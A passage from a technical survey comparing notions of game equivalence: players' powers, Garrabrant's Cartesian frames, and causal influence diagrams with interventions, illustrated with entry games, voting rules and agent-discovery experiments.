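Two lists satisfy these three conditions if and only if they are the basic powers of two players in some game, possibly with imperfect information.

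Some combinations of powers can arise only in games with hidden moves. In the guessing stage of the coin game, every strategy of either player leaves both results possible, so each player has just one basic power, {Ana gets the coin, Ben gets the coin}. With perfect information, one of them could force a win.

The proof again constructs a game with two moves, but E now moves without seeing A's move. A chooses a set *X* from their list, an outcome *x* in *X*, and either 0 or 1. E chooses a set *Y* from their own list, either 0 or 1, and a rule that picks an outcome in both *X* and *Y* for each of A's possible moves. If the two numbers match and *x* is in *Y*, the rule must pick *x*. Otherwise, it can pick any outcome in both sets. The numbers ensure that every outcome in the chosen sets can occur.

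For perfect information, van Benthem and colleagues conjectured in 2019, but did not prove, that consistency, exhaustiveness and a form of determinacy are enough. Two moves are no longer sufficient. In one of their examples, A can stop at p or continue, E can then stop at q or continue, and A finally chooses between r and s. A's basic powers are {p}, {q, r} and {q, s}, and E's are {p, q} and {p, r, s}. If A instead chose among {p}, {q, r} and {q, s} in a single move and E then picked an outcome from that set, E could answer {q, r} with q and {q, s} with s, and so would also have the basic power {p, q, s}. A two-move game in which E goes first doesn't give the players the original powers either.

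In the strategic form, the set of outcomes in each row is a basic power of the row player, and the set in each column is a basic power of the column player. Merging duplicate rows or columns removes none of these sets, so games with the same reduced strategic form have the same basic powers. But games with the same basic powers can have different reduced strategic forms. Van Benthem and colleagues show this with tables of zeros and ones, which we can read as two people trying to meet.

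| One café | Go | Stay home |
|---|---|---|
| Go | meet | miss |
| Stay home | miss | miss |

| Two cafés | North café | South café | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| North café | meet | miss | miss |
| South café | miss | meet | miss |
| Stay home | miss | miss | miss |

In both games, going out leaves both results possible, and staying home ensures the two people miss each other. Each player therefore has the same basic powers in both, {meet, miss} and {miss}. But in the game with two cafés, each player also has to guess where the other will go. Basic powers show which results a player's choice leaves possible, but not which of the other player's choices lead to each result.

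In the idle-button pair, Ben can force either x or y and Ana can force neither, whether or not she first presses a red or green button while he watches. Each player therefore has the same powers in both games. With the buttons, however, Ben can plan to answer red with x and green with y, which gives him the additional basic power {x, y}. He can use Ana's otherwise pointless move to let her decide the outcome.

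| Pair of trees | Bisimilar | Same basic powers | Same powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed entry, or hidden entry | no | yes | yes |
| A moves first, or E moves first | no | no | yes |
| With idle buttons, or without | no | no | yes |

Neither bisimulation nor equality of basic powers is finer than the other. The table includes trees that have the same basic powers but are not bisimilar, and duplicate moves give the reverse case. Suppose Ana has to press a button before Ben chooses x or y, and compare a tree where she has one button with a tree where she has two buttons with the same label. The trees are bisimilar, but Ben has the basic power {x, y} only in the second, because there he can respond differently to each button.

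Van Benthem and colleagues remove this mismatch by allowing strategies that leave several of a player's own moves open. Ben then has the basic power {x, y} even without any buttons, because he can follow a plan that permits either choice. Under this definition, bisimilar trees always have the same basic powers, and the two trees in the distribution pair are still distinguished. However, {x, y} no longer shows that Ben has left anything to Ana, because he may only have left his own choice open.

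### Powers of groups

Players who have no control individually may have some as a group. Suppose three people vote simultaneously for x or y. Under majority rule, nobody can force either result alone, but any two can force x by both voting for it. Under another rule, x wins if an odd number of people vote for it. Two voters can't force either result under this rule, because the third can always change it. Individual powers and basic powers are the same under both rules, so comparing only individuals would miss the difference.

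An effectivity function lists, for every group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force through some joint action. In Marc Pauly's coalition logic, the sentence [C]φ is true if group C can ensure φ. Pauly also studied which effectivity functions can come from a game in which everyone moves simultaneously. One requirement is that if one group can force *X* and another group with no members in common can force *Y*, together they can force an outcome in both *X* and *Y*, since neither group loses its abilities when they act at the same time.

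Chen and colleagues call the sets that a group can force its alpha powers, and the exact sets left possible by its joint actions its actual powers. Actual powers extend basic powers to groups. With exactly two players, four conditions characterise the actual powers that can arise:

- The empty group has at most one actual power, which contains everything that can happen next.
- No group has the empty set as an actual power.
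- Each actual power of a larger group lies within some actual power of any smaller group it contains.
- Each actual power of a smaller group is a union of actual powers of any larger group that contains it.

These conditions cover a wider class of games than usual. Standard models make three assumptions that can fail. Seriality means that there is always something to do next, but a finished game of rock-paper-scissors has no further moves. Independence means that separate groups can combine any of their available actions, but two people can't sit on the same chair. Determinism means that everyone's actions together settle the result, but a vase on a tilted table may or may not fall. Keeping or dropping each assumption gives eight classes of games. For each class, Chen and colleagues prove one representation theorem for alpha powers and another for actual powers, adding a condition for every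 assumption they keep.

With three players, the four conditions are no longer sufficient, because groups can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose players *a*, *b* and *c* have a joint action that leaves exactly *t*₁ and *t*₂ possible. Suppose also that the only actual power of *a* and *b* that contains both results is {*t*₁, *t*₂, *u*}, and the only one of *a* and *c* is {*t*₁, *t*₂, *v*}. Player *a* does the same thing in both pairs, so *a*'s action alone must leave *t*₁, *t*₂, *u* and *v* all possible. But *a* may have only {*t*₁, *t*₂, *u*} and {*t*₁, *t*₂, *v*} as actual powers. Chen and colleagues construct lists of this kind that satisfy all four conditions, although no game can produce them.

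Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, extend the results to any finite number of players for the four classes that do not assume independence. For actual powers, they also require the powers of overlapping groups to fit together. They characterise the four classes with independence only by using abstract stand-ins for joint actions, rather than conditions on the powers themselves. Ordinary simultaneous games assume independence, so their actual powers still have no direct characterisation for three or more players.

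### Power without knowledge

All these notions describe what strategies can achieve, but a player may not know which strategy to use. Philosophers distinguish knowing that some answer will win (*de dicto*) from knowing of a particular answer that it will (*de re*). In the coin game, Ana has only the first kind of knowledge. If *K* means "Ana knows that", the difference lies in where *K* stands:

- *K*("left" wins or "right" wins) is true.
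- *K*("left" wins) or *K*("right" wins) is false.

If we ignored Ana's information set, the plan "name the hand that holds the coin" would count as a winning strategy, and she would have the power to win. This is a serious objection to any account of agency based on powers, because such an account would credit players with control they cannot use.

The standard reply is to allow only strategies of the usual, uniform kind, which name one move for each information set. This rules out Ana's supposed winning strategy. Van Benthem also describes uniform strategies in terms of knowledge. A player who can't tell where the coin is can't use the instruction "if the coin is on the left, say left", but can use "if you know that the coin is on the left, say left", because players can tell what they know. In finite games, the uniform strategies are exactly those that players can write using only conditions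 about what they know, in a language that can also refer to earlier moves.

Uniform strategies answer the objection when we calculate powers from the start of the game, but not always when we calculate them partway through. Suppose Ben has hidden the coin in his left hand. "Say left, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy and wins from this position, but Ana has no reason to prefer it to "say right". A better test requires a single strategy that works from every position the player considers possible. Ana fails this test because "left" would lose if the coin were in Ben's right hand.

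A language with operators for both power and knowledge can express such differences. It can distinguish "Ana knows that she can force φ", which is about what she knows before she acts, from "Ana can ensure that she will know φ", which is about what she knows afterwards. Van Benthem treats the principle that the first implies the second as a version of perfect recall. Van Benthem and colleagues conclude that once games include hidden information, which ones are equivalent also depends on the kind of players we have in mind.

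The combined language distinguishes the two entry games, even though the players have the same powers and basic powers in both. Once the entrant has come in, "the incumbent knows that it can force a price war" is true in the observed-entry game but false in the hidden-entry game, because there the incumbent doesn't know whether the entrant came in or stayed out.

The matching form of bisimulation requires both players' moves and their uncertainty to correspond. If two positions are linked, every position that a player cannot distinguish from the first must be linked to one that the same player cannot distinguish from the second, and vice versa. The entry games fail this condition even if we add a pointless move for the incumbent after it sees the entrant stay out, because the trees still differ in what the incumbent knows.

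## Agent and environment as a table: Cartesian frames

Most of the rules so far start from a game tree and specify which details to ignore. Scott Garrabrant instead starts from a table of options and results and tries to recover what a player can observe and when. Garrabrant works in agent foundations, where researchers look for a mathematical account of what an agent is. The theory of Cartesian frames first appeared in a sequence of twelve forum posts that began with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* in October 2020. The following year, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of it to philosophers.

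Most models of agency assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment, which inputs cross in one direction and outputs in the other. The location of that boundary is not obvious. When someone speaks, the output could be the movement of their mouth or the words. Garrabrant therefore takes only the agent's options and their results as given, and uses them to define counterparts of inputs and outputs.

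### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of ways the environment could be, and the function · gives a world *a* · *e* for each option *a* and environment *e*. A finite frame is a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. A "world" can be anything from a complete history of the universe to a brief description of one result. Other players belong to the environment.

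Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing a route without knowing the weather. Each world is a number representing how much she likes the result.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Three definitions replace the idea of an output. A set *S* of worlds is

- ensurable if at least one row lies entirely in *S*
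- preventable if at least one row has no entry in *S*
- controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

The ensurable sets are the same as the agent's powers. The driver can ensure {5} by taking the highway and {6} by taking the country road, and each route prevents the other result, so both sets are controllable. She can prevent {7} but not ensure it, because a 7 requires sunshine as well as the seaside route. Before she discovered the country road, she could control no set. Both of the other routes can lead to a 5, so she could not prevent any set containing 5 or ensure any set without it.

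The counterpart of an input is an observable set. Roughly, *S* is observable if the agent can make its choice depend on whether the world is in *S*. More precisely, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁ there must be an option *a* such that, for every environment *e*,

- *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e* if *a* · *e* is in *S*
- *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e* if *a* · *e* is not in *S*.

Garrabrant's slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), illustrate this with an agent who either carries an umbrella or doesn't, in rain or in sun. An agent who can't see the weather has two options and can't observe rain, because neither option amounts to "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none". An agent who can see the weather has four options, including that one, and can observe rain.

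As long as there is at least one possible environment, no set is both controllable and observable. Suppose *S* is controllable, so one option *a*₁ always leads into *S* and another option *a*₀ never does. If *S* were also observable, there would be an option that gives the same result as *a*₀ whenever it leads into *S* and the same result as *a*₁ whenever it leads outside *S*. In any environment, that option would have to lead either into *S*, which is impossible because *a*₀ never does, or outside *S*, which is impossible because *a*₁ never does.

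Oddly, under this definition an agent with only one option can observe everything, because every conditional plan is the plan it already has. Garrabrant accepts this because "observable" here means only that an agent can condition its choices on something, not that it has looked at it.

### Merging identical rows and columns

Sometimes two frames differ only in that one lists the same option or environment more than once. The biextensional collapse of a frame merges identical rows and identical columns, and two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same except for the names of the rows and columns. For example, if the driver rules out the seaside, the weather no longer matters to her, so the columns for rain, cloud and sun become identical and merge into one.

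Biextensional equivalence preserves the set of worlds that can occur, along with the ensurable, preventable, controllable and observable sets. For ensurable sets, this is because merging identical columns removes only duplicate entries from each row, and merging identical rows leaves one copy of each. The rows of the collapsed table therefore contain the same sets of worlds as the rows of the original, so *S* contains a whole row of one table exactly when it contains a whole row of the other. The same argument covers preventable and controllable sets. Garrabrant gives the longer proof for observable sets in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020).

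In *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020), Garrabrant values this relation because it puts less weight on possible agents and environments and more on differences between worlds. Suppose someone can stay home or go for a walk, and can think about green or red. The agent has four different options if the worlds include the thought, but the four rows collapse to two if they don't. Anyone who considers the thought important can therefore include it in the worlds instead of treating it as a separate fact about the agent.

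### The verdicts on the running pairs

In a two-player game form without chance moves, we can take one player as the agent, the other as the environment and the outcomes as the worlds. The frame is then the strategic form, and its collapse is the reduced strategic form. Either player can be the agent, because swapping them only turns rows into columns.

Biextensional equivalence therefore gives the same results as Thompson's equivalence for these three pairs. The two entry games have the same table, so they are equivalent. The two trees in the distribution pair are not equivalent, and neither are the trees with and without idle buttons.

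The two approaches diverge beyond this simple case. Frames put chance moves into the environment without probabilities, so a fair coin and a loaded coin give the same frame. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work. With three or more players, the environment contains everyone except the agent, and the table no longer shows which of them did what. It can still reveal more than a list of powers. The two voting rules discussed earlier, majority rule and the rule that x needs an odd number of votes, give each individual voter the same powers and basic powers. But only majority rule gives a voter a table with a column in which x wins whatever that voter does.

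Frames also allow a comparison of strength. A morphism from a frame *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) to a frame *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

*g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *a* · *h*(*f*)

for every *a* in *A* and *f* in *F*. Anything that can result from *g*(*a*) in *D* can therefore result from *a* in *C*, so if *a* ensures *S*, *g*(*a*) does too. For Garrabrant, a morphism from *C* to *D* therefore shows that *D*'s agent is no weaker than *C*'s. The driver with three routes is at least as strong as the driver with two.

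With player A as the agent, a morphism from the A-first tree to the E-first tree sends A's "left" to "left, left" and "right" to "right, right", and leaves E's moves unchanged. No morphism goes the other way, because A's replies "left, right" and "right, left" have no counterpart in the A-first tree. A is therefore strictly stronger when moving second, even though A can ensure the same sets of outcomes in both trees. Swapping agent and environment reverses the direction of a morphism, so E is also stronger when moving second. Power equivalence does not reflect this advantage of replying to the other player's move.

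### What counts as a world

Frames have no information sets, so what a player can observe has to be derived from the table. When worlds are outcomes, an event can count as observable even if the player never sees it. In the hidden-entry game, the incumbent chooses without knowing whether the entrant has come in. Entry, the set {price war, shared market}, is still observable in the incumbent's frame, because the incumbent can carry out every plan conditional on entry without seeing anything. For example, a plan to fight after entry and share otherwise has the same results as choosing "fight", since both lead to the monopoly if the entrant stays out.

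Garrabrant describes the same effect in a version of the umbrella example with a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent can "observe" the meteor because none of the agent's choices make a difference if it strikes. The agent also controls nothing, since every row contains the meteor world. The incumbent controls nothing in either entry game for the same reason.

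The opposite error occurs in the E-first tree, where A does see E's move. The outcome p can follow either of E's moves, so no set of outcomes corresponds to "E moved left", and in the frame A can observe only the empty set and the set of all outcomes.

Both oddities disappear if each world is a complete path through the tree. In the hidden-entry game, a monopoly in which the incumbent was ready to fight is then a different world from one in which it was ready to share. The incumbent has no option that leads to a price war after entry and to a ready-to-share monopoly otherwise, so it cannot observe entry. In the E-first tree, the two paths to p are different worlds, and A can observe E's move.

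This change also means that the two entry trees are no longer equivalent, because the observed-entry tree has three paths and the hidden-entry tree has four. With paths as worlds, the collapsed frame of a two-player game is the table of paths that Battigalli and colleagues use, so biextensional equivalence becomes behavioural equivalence if we allow the paths to be renamed. The classical rule and behavioural equivalence thus merge duplicates in the same way and differ only in what a world is.

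In *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), Garrabrant proves that equivalent frames remain equivalent when we leave some detail out of the worlds. Frames that are not equivalent can also become equivalent this way, as the entry pair shows.

Leaving out detail can also make more sets observable. In Garrabrant's example, an AI system receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, which leaves it cool. It can also waste energy and give either of those answers while hot. If the worlds include only whether the number is prime and whether the answer was correct, the system can observe whether the number is prime, because it can make its answer depend on that. If they also include whether the system is hot, it can't, because no option gives a cool "prime" for prime numbers and a cool "not prime" for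 the others. The system has to heat up to tell them apart.

### Recovering the order of events

A table doesn't show the order of events, and Garrabrant describes much of the project as an attempt to infer game trees from strategic forms. The rule that no set is both observable and controllable gives a first hint of that order, since the facts an agent can observe must in some sense come before those it controls. But a single frame covers all of an agent's choices at once, so it can't directly represent an agent that acts, learns something and then acts again.

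*Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post in the sequence, addresses this with an example in which Yosef and Zoe build a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef then picks the third. The world is the finished number. Yosef has eight options, because he can combine either first digit with any of four ways of responding to the second. Zoe has four ways of responding to Yosef's first digit. The second digit is not observable in Yosef's frame, because he can't base the first digit on it.

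Garrabrant then moves Yosef's first choice into the environment, an operation called externalizing. The new agent chooses only the third digit, but can make it depend on both earlier digits. There are four possible pairs of earlier digits and two possible third digits for each, so the agent has 2⁴ = 16 options. The second digit is observable in this new frame, so Garrabrant says it is observable after Yosef picks the first.

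More generally, Garrabrant represents each moment by a partition of the worlds that groups histories that agree up to that moment. Later partitions are finer because more has happened. Externalizing everything up to each moment gives a sequence of frames. Garrabrant proves that along this sequence the controllable sets can only shrink and the observable sets can only grow, so over time the agent trades control for the ability to respond to more of what has happened.

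This method's weakness is that someone has to supply the partitions. The definition allows any partition, including one based on the third digit alone, which doesn't correspond to any moment in the game. The method is therefore more useful for representing a known order than for discovering an unknown one. Garrabrant considered this part unfinished and suggested looking at which partitions a part of the agent could choose while observing which others.

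Battigalli and colleagues had already solved a version of this problem for many games, since their procedure needs only the table of paths. Neither method can recover the order of moves in the entry game from a table of outcomes, because the table is the same whether entry is observed or hidden.

### Where the agent ends

Whether two game trees are the same also depends on who counts as the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues model a team and each of its members as separate agents. Each member's environment includes the rest of the team, while the team's single choice combines the choices of all its members.

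If we treat A and E as a team in the distribution pair, nobody is left in the environment, so the table has a single column. After we merge identical rows, the team has the same three options, p, q and r, in both trees, so the trees are equivalent. By the same reasoning, any two game forms without chance moves are equivalent for the team of all players if they have the same possible outcomes.

| Pair of trees | One player as agent, worlds are outcomes | One player as agent, worlds are paths | Both players as agent, worlds are outcomes |
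|---|---|---|---|
| A moves first, or E moves first | different | different | same |
| Observed entry, or hidden entry | same | different | same |
| With idle buttons, or without | different | different | same |

The framework's answer to whether two games are the same depends on what its user builds in, and someone looking for a single correct notion of sameness could object to that. Garrabrant wouldn't regard it as a fault, since in the theory each frame is one way of dividing up the world and none has special status. The rules of a game limit the choice of agent by naming the players, but they don't specify whether a world is an outcome or a path, so the disagreement over the entry pair remains.

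Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this kind of relativity to the question of whether something is an agent at all. They come from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, and they start from four conditions that philosophers and biologists have proposed for agency. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice:

- An agent must have a boundary. A person using a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick.
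- It must be the source of its own actions. Whether it is can depend on which variables a causal model includes.
- It must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have exactly that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- It must adapt to its inputs. A system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule it follows.

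Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame. This is broader than a Cartesian frame, which includes a boundary but no goals. They conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They describe the choices as arbitrary, but their examples show only that a choice is necessary, not that all choices are equally good. They want principles for choosing between frames, such as how well each one predicts a system's behaviour. It would also help to know how verdicts change from one frame to another. Garrabrant's theorems provide part of the answer for Cartesian frames by showing what stays the same when worlds become less detailed or when part of the agent moves into the environment.

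### Actions without beliefs or goals

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit looks for a theory of agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation made up of departments. The theory should describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object, one that can also represent beliefs and goals. Cartesian frames meet the first requirement, because a team and its members each have a frame. Kulveit calls them a "nice stab" in this direction but finds them better suited to actions than to "beliefs, goals or intentionality".

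Garrabrant intended the theory to describe what agents could do, and left open whether to add utilities and actual behaviour later. The lack of goals is not a problem when comparing game forms, which also leave out preferences.

The lack of beliefs is more serious, because the two entry games differ in what the incumbent knows when it chooses. Garrabrant's "assume" operation, which deletes columns, can represent what the incumbent can do once a rival has entered. Deleting the column in which the entrant stays out leaves the incumbent with full control over whether there is a price war. But the result is the same whether entry is observed or hidden, and the resulting frame does not represent whether the incumbent knows it has this control.

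## What an intervention would reveal: causal models of games

A Cartesian frame cannot represent whether the incumbent knows that a rival has entered. One way to find out is to force the rival to enter, which may change the incumbent's response if it can see what the rival does but won't if it can't. Causal modellers call such a change from outside an intervention. On the causal view, two descriptions of a game are the same only if every intervention would have the same effect in both.

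### Games as diagrams of variables

In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) argue that trees and tables obscure much of the structure of real games. They build games from variables instead of positions. A multi-agent influence diagram has three kinds:

- Chance variables take their values with given probabilities, which may depend on other variables.
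- Decision variables each belong to a player, who chooses the value.
- Utility variables are payoffs, and each player tries to maximise the expected sum of their own.

Arrows connect the variables and cannot form a loop. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that its value depends on the variable at the other end. An arrow into a decision variable, called an information link, means that the player knows the other variable's value when deciding. These links serve the same purpose as information sets, since a missing link means that the player has to decide without knowing that variable's value.

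The entry games become two diagrams that differ by one link.

```
Observed entry                     Hidden entry

Entry ────────→ Response           Entry            Response
  │                │                 │                 │
  └───→ Market ←───┘                 └───→ Market ←────┘
          │                                  │
          ↓                                  ↓
       Profits                            Profits
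```

"Entry" is the entrant's decision and "Response" is the incumbent's. "Market" is a chance variable with no randomness, because the two decisions determine whether there is a monopoly, a price war or a shared market. "Profits" stands for two utility variables, one for each firm.

The observed-entry diagram contains slightly more than the original tree because a variable always has a value. The incumbent now responds even if the entrant stays out, although the response then has no effect. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the drawbacks of diagrams, which don't show when a game stops early on some paths and continues on others.

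The distribution pair fits the same pattern. In both trees, the outcome is p if A moves left, and E's move decides between q and r if A moves right. The trees differ only in the information link, which runs from A's move to E's in the A-first tree and from E's move to A's in the E-first tree. So, apart from names, one diagram covers both running pairs, with a link between the decisions that can point either way or be absent.

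A diagram does not record the order of moves that nobody observes. To turn one into a tree, we list the variables in any order that respects the arrows and branch on each in turn. Two nodes for the same decision go into one information set if the player has seen the same values on the way to both. The link forces the entrant to come first when entry is observed, but either firm can come first when entry is hidden, which gives the two trees that interchange connects. Hammond and colleagues therefore convert a diagram into a set of trees, one for each permissible order, so interchange follows from the notation and needs no separate argument.

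Diagrams also show whose plans a player needs to know. In Koller and Milch's terms, decision *D*′ is strategically relevant to decision *D* if whoever makes *D* needs to know the rule for *D*′ to find the best rule for *D*. An incumbent that can see entry doesn't need to know how the entrant decides, but the entrant needs to know how the incumbent will respond, so we can solve the game by starting with the incumbent. When entry is hidden, each firm needs to know the other's rule, so we can't solve the game by starting with either one.

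### Before or after the players choose

An arrow between chance variables in an influence diagram may record only a correlation. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a diagram whose arrows show causal influence whatever rules the players follow, so that an intervention on a variable can affect only what lies downstream of it. Once the players have chosen their decision rules π, the probability of a complete set of values *v* is a product with one factor for each variable:

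Pr^π(*v*) = ∏ Pr(*v*_X | parents of *X*) × ∏ π_D(*v*_D | parents of *D*)

The left-hand product covers the chance and utility variables *X*, and the right-hand one covers the decisions *D*. Forcing a variable to take some value removes its factor and leaves the others unchanged.

This calculation assumes that the players keep their rules. If they hear about the intervention in time, they may choose different ones. To represent this, Hammond and colleagues give every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which is the player's decision rule if the variable is a decision and the probabilities that govern the variable otherwise. Arrows between mechanism variables show what each player takes into account when choosing a rule. These arrows may form loops, because two players' rules can depend on each other.

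A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the players have chosen their rules, whereas a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable and the players can adapt to it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with repeated play. An intervention on a mechanism lasts for every round, so players can learn about it, while one on an ordinary variable affects a single round after they have finished learning.

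This difference determines whether the incumbent's threat works. With the payoffs used earlier, the entrant in the observed-entry game expects the incumbent to share, so it enters. If someone then forces the incumbent to fight, both firms lose 1 in a price war. If someone instead fixes the incumbent's rule as "fight any entrant" before the entrant chooses its own rule, the entrant stays out and the incumbent earns 2. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses pre-policy interventions to represent this kind of commitment, by which a player gains an advantage over others. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to steer groups of learning agents towards a desired outcome.

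A game can have several equilibria, so a causal question about it can have a range of answers. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm's hiring system decides based only on whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one or 1 by rejecting a hard one. If someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff lies between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on how the system treats graduates in equilibrium. If the firm knows in advance that every worker will go, it hires them all, because a degree no longer helps it tell hard workers from lazy ones, and the worker's expected payoff is exactly 3.5. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes the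 equilibrium concept, the rule for selecting among equilibria and the information structure in the definition of a game. Two games with the same diagram could therefore differ because their players settle on different equilibria.

An intervention can also remove an information link, which is the only difference between observed and hidden entry. Hammond and colleagues model a British regulator's proposal to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In the diagram, the ban deletes the links from a customer's current insurer to the prices that the two firms set. In the model, this lowers a customer's average gain (the value of the policy minus the price and any switching cost) from £52 to about £23, although the regulator expected customers to benefit. Many customers never switch and the rest find switching costly, so firms that must charge everyone the same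 do better with high prices. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, the gain would rise to £72. The model is very simple, but it shows that removing information links can change the result even for a player who sees the same things as before.

### What survives translation

Hammond and colleagues call a tree and a diagram equivalent if each player's strategies in the tree correspond one-to-one to policies in the diagram, and corresponding strategies and policies give every player the same expected payoff. Policies that differ only in situations that cannot arise count as the same policy. Their conversions in both directions produce equivalent games and preserve Nash equilibria (the ordinary equilibria described earlier) and trembling-hand perfect equilibria, which remain reasonable when players make rare mistakes.

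Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also one of the tree, but the converse can fail because the diagram may have more subgames. Suppose the firm in the job example cares only whether the worker studied. In the tree, the firm's information sets join nodes with different temperaments, so no smaller part of the tree is a subgame. The diagram has no arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff, so we can analyse the firm's decision separately. Subgame perfection in the diagram therefore rules out some empty threats that it allows in the tree.

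Two game trees can have equal payoffs but differ in which causal questions they can be used to answer. In the original observed-entry tree, "How did the incumbent respond?" has no answer if the entrant stayed out. A tree also fixes the order of all moves, and an intervention can make a move depend only on what comes earlier.

The order matters even more for counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened if something had gone differently. Suppose Ana calls "tails" on a coin toss she can't see, and the coin lands heads. Would she have won with "heads"? Hammond and colleagues describe a method for trees that keeps the outcomes of chance events before the changed move and redraws later ones. If the toss comes before the call in the tree, Ana would certainly have won. If it comes after, she would have had an even chance. Yet if we intervene to make her call "heads", she wins equally often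 in both trees. Interchange therefore preserves the effects of interventions but can change counterfactuals. The remedy is to put all randomness at the top of the tree and let every later event depend on it in a fixed way.

### Finding decisions by experiment

So far, someone has had to state which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues instead propose a test, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

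Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, and ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75. Otherwise, it slips on ice to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

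The experiment changes *p* or *q*, lets the mouse learn about the change, and records whether it chooses differently.

| Conditions | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| *p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |

The mouse's rule responds to both numbers. To check whether it responds because of the consequences of the mouse's choice, we make the mouse's final position independent of that choice. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to choose differently. If the rule stops responding to where the cheese is, the choice is a decision.

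A similar step identifies the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. The payoff from the cheese has no effects to cut off, and the mouse's decision rule still responds to changes in how that payoff depends on position. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the payoff as a utility variable.

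By this test, Ana's idle button is a decision if Ben can see it and she cares whether he picks x or y. Fixing Ben's rule as "x after red, y after green" gives her a reason to choose one color, and reversing the rule gives her a reason to choose the other. If Ben can't see the button, it fails the test because no change to his rule could give it a consequence. This matches Thompson's transformations, which can remove the hidden button but not the visible one.

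Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that all agents choose optimally in every situation and never switch between equally good rules without a reason, and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its parents. Another assumption is that no two agents share a utility variable. When a robot assists a human and both have the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so it cannot distinguish a game between players with the same goal from a one-player game.

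### Merging moves and losing interventions

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives two standards for comparing causal models with the same variables. Models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities when nobody interferes, and interventionally equivalent if they do so after every intervention. The distinction matters for the two entry games because their records are identical if the entrant always enters and the incumbent always shares.

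We can extend interventional equivalence to games by requiring a one-to-one match between the players' decision rules, such that matching rules give the same results under every intervention. None of the three pairs used as running examples meets this standard.

| Pair of trees | Difference between the diagrams | Intervention that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Observed entry, or hidden entry | one information link | Force entry: the response can change only if entry is observed |
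| A moves first, or E moves first | the link points the other way | Force E's move: A's move can change only if E moves first |
| With idle buttons, or without | one extra variable with a link to Ben's choice | Force a button press: without buttons, this is impossible |

Whether interventions can distinguish the two entry games depends on whether we observe the incumbent's response. Suppose we can intervene on both decisions but observe only the market. In the observed-entry game, any two incumbent rules that prescribe the same action after entry then always give the same results. Once we merge such rules, each game has one rule for fighting entrants and one for sharing the market with them, and no intervention on the decisions separates the games. But this comparison holds the rules fixed. If the firms choose their rules by subgame perfection and someone then forces the rival to enter, the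 firms always share the market when entry is observed, but hidden entry can also lead to a price war because the incumbent may have planned to fight.

Merging two moves removes a variable on which someone could have intervened. For example, a firm decides whether to enter a market and then what size of shop to open. The two-step diagram has separate variables for entry and size. Coalescing replaces them with one variable, the firm's plan, whose values are "stay out", "small shop" and "large shop". If the city orders the firm to open a shop but lets it choose the size, we can model this in the two-step game by forcing entry and letting the firm's rule for size determine the result. In the merged game, we can only force a complete plan, so we would have to fix the size too.

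Instructions that the reduced strategic form discards can matter under an intervention. The strategies "stay out, but would open a small shop" and "stay out, but would open a large shop" are duplicates as long as the firm carries out its own decision, but they lead to different results if the city forces the firm to enter.

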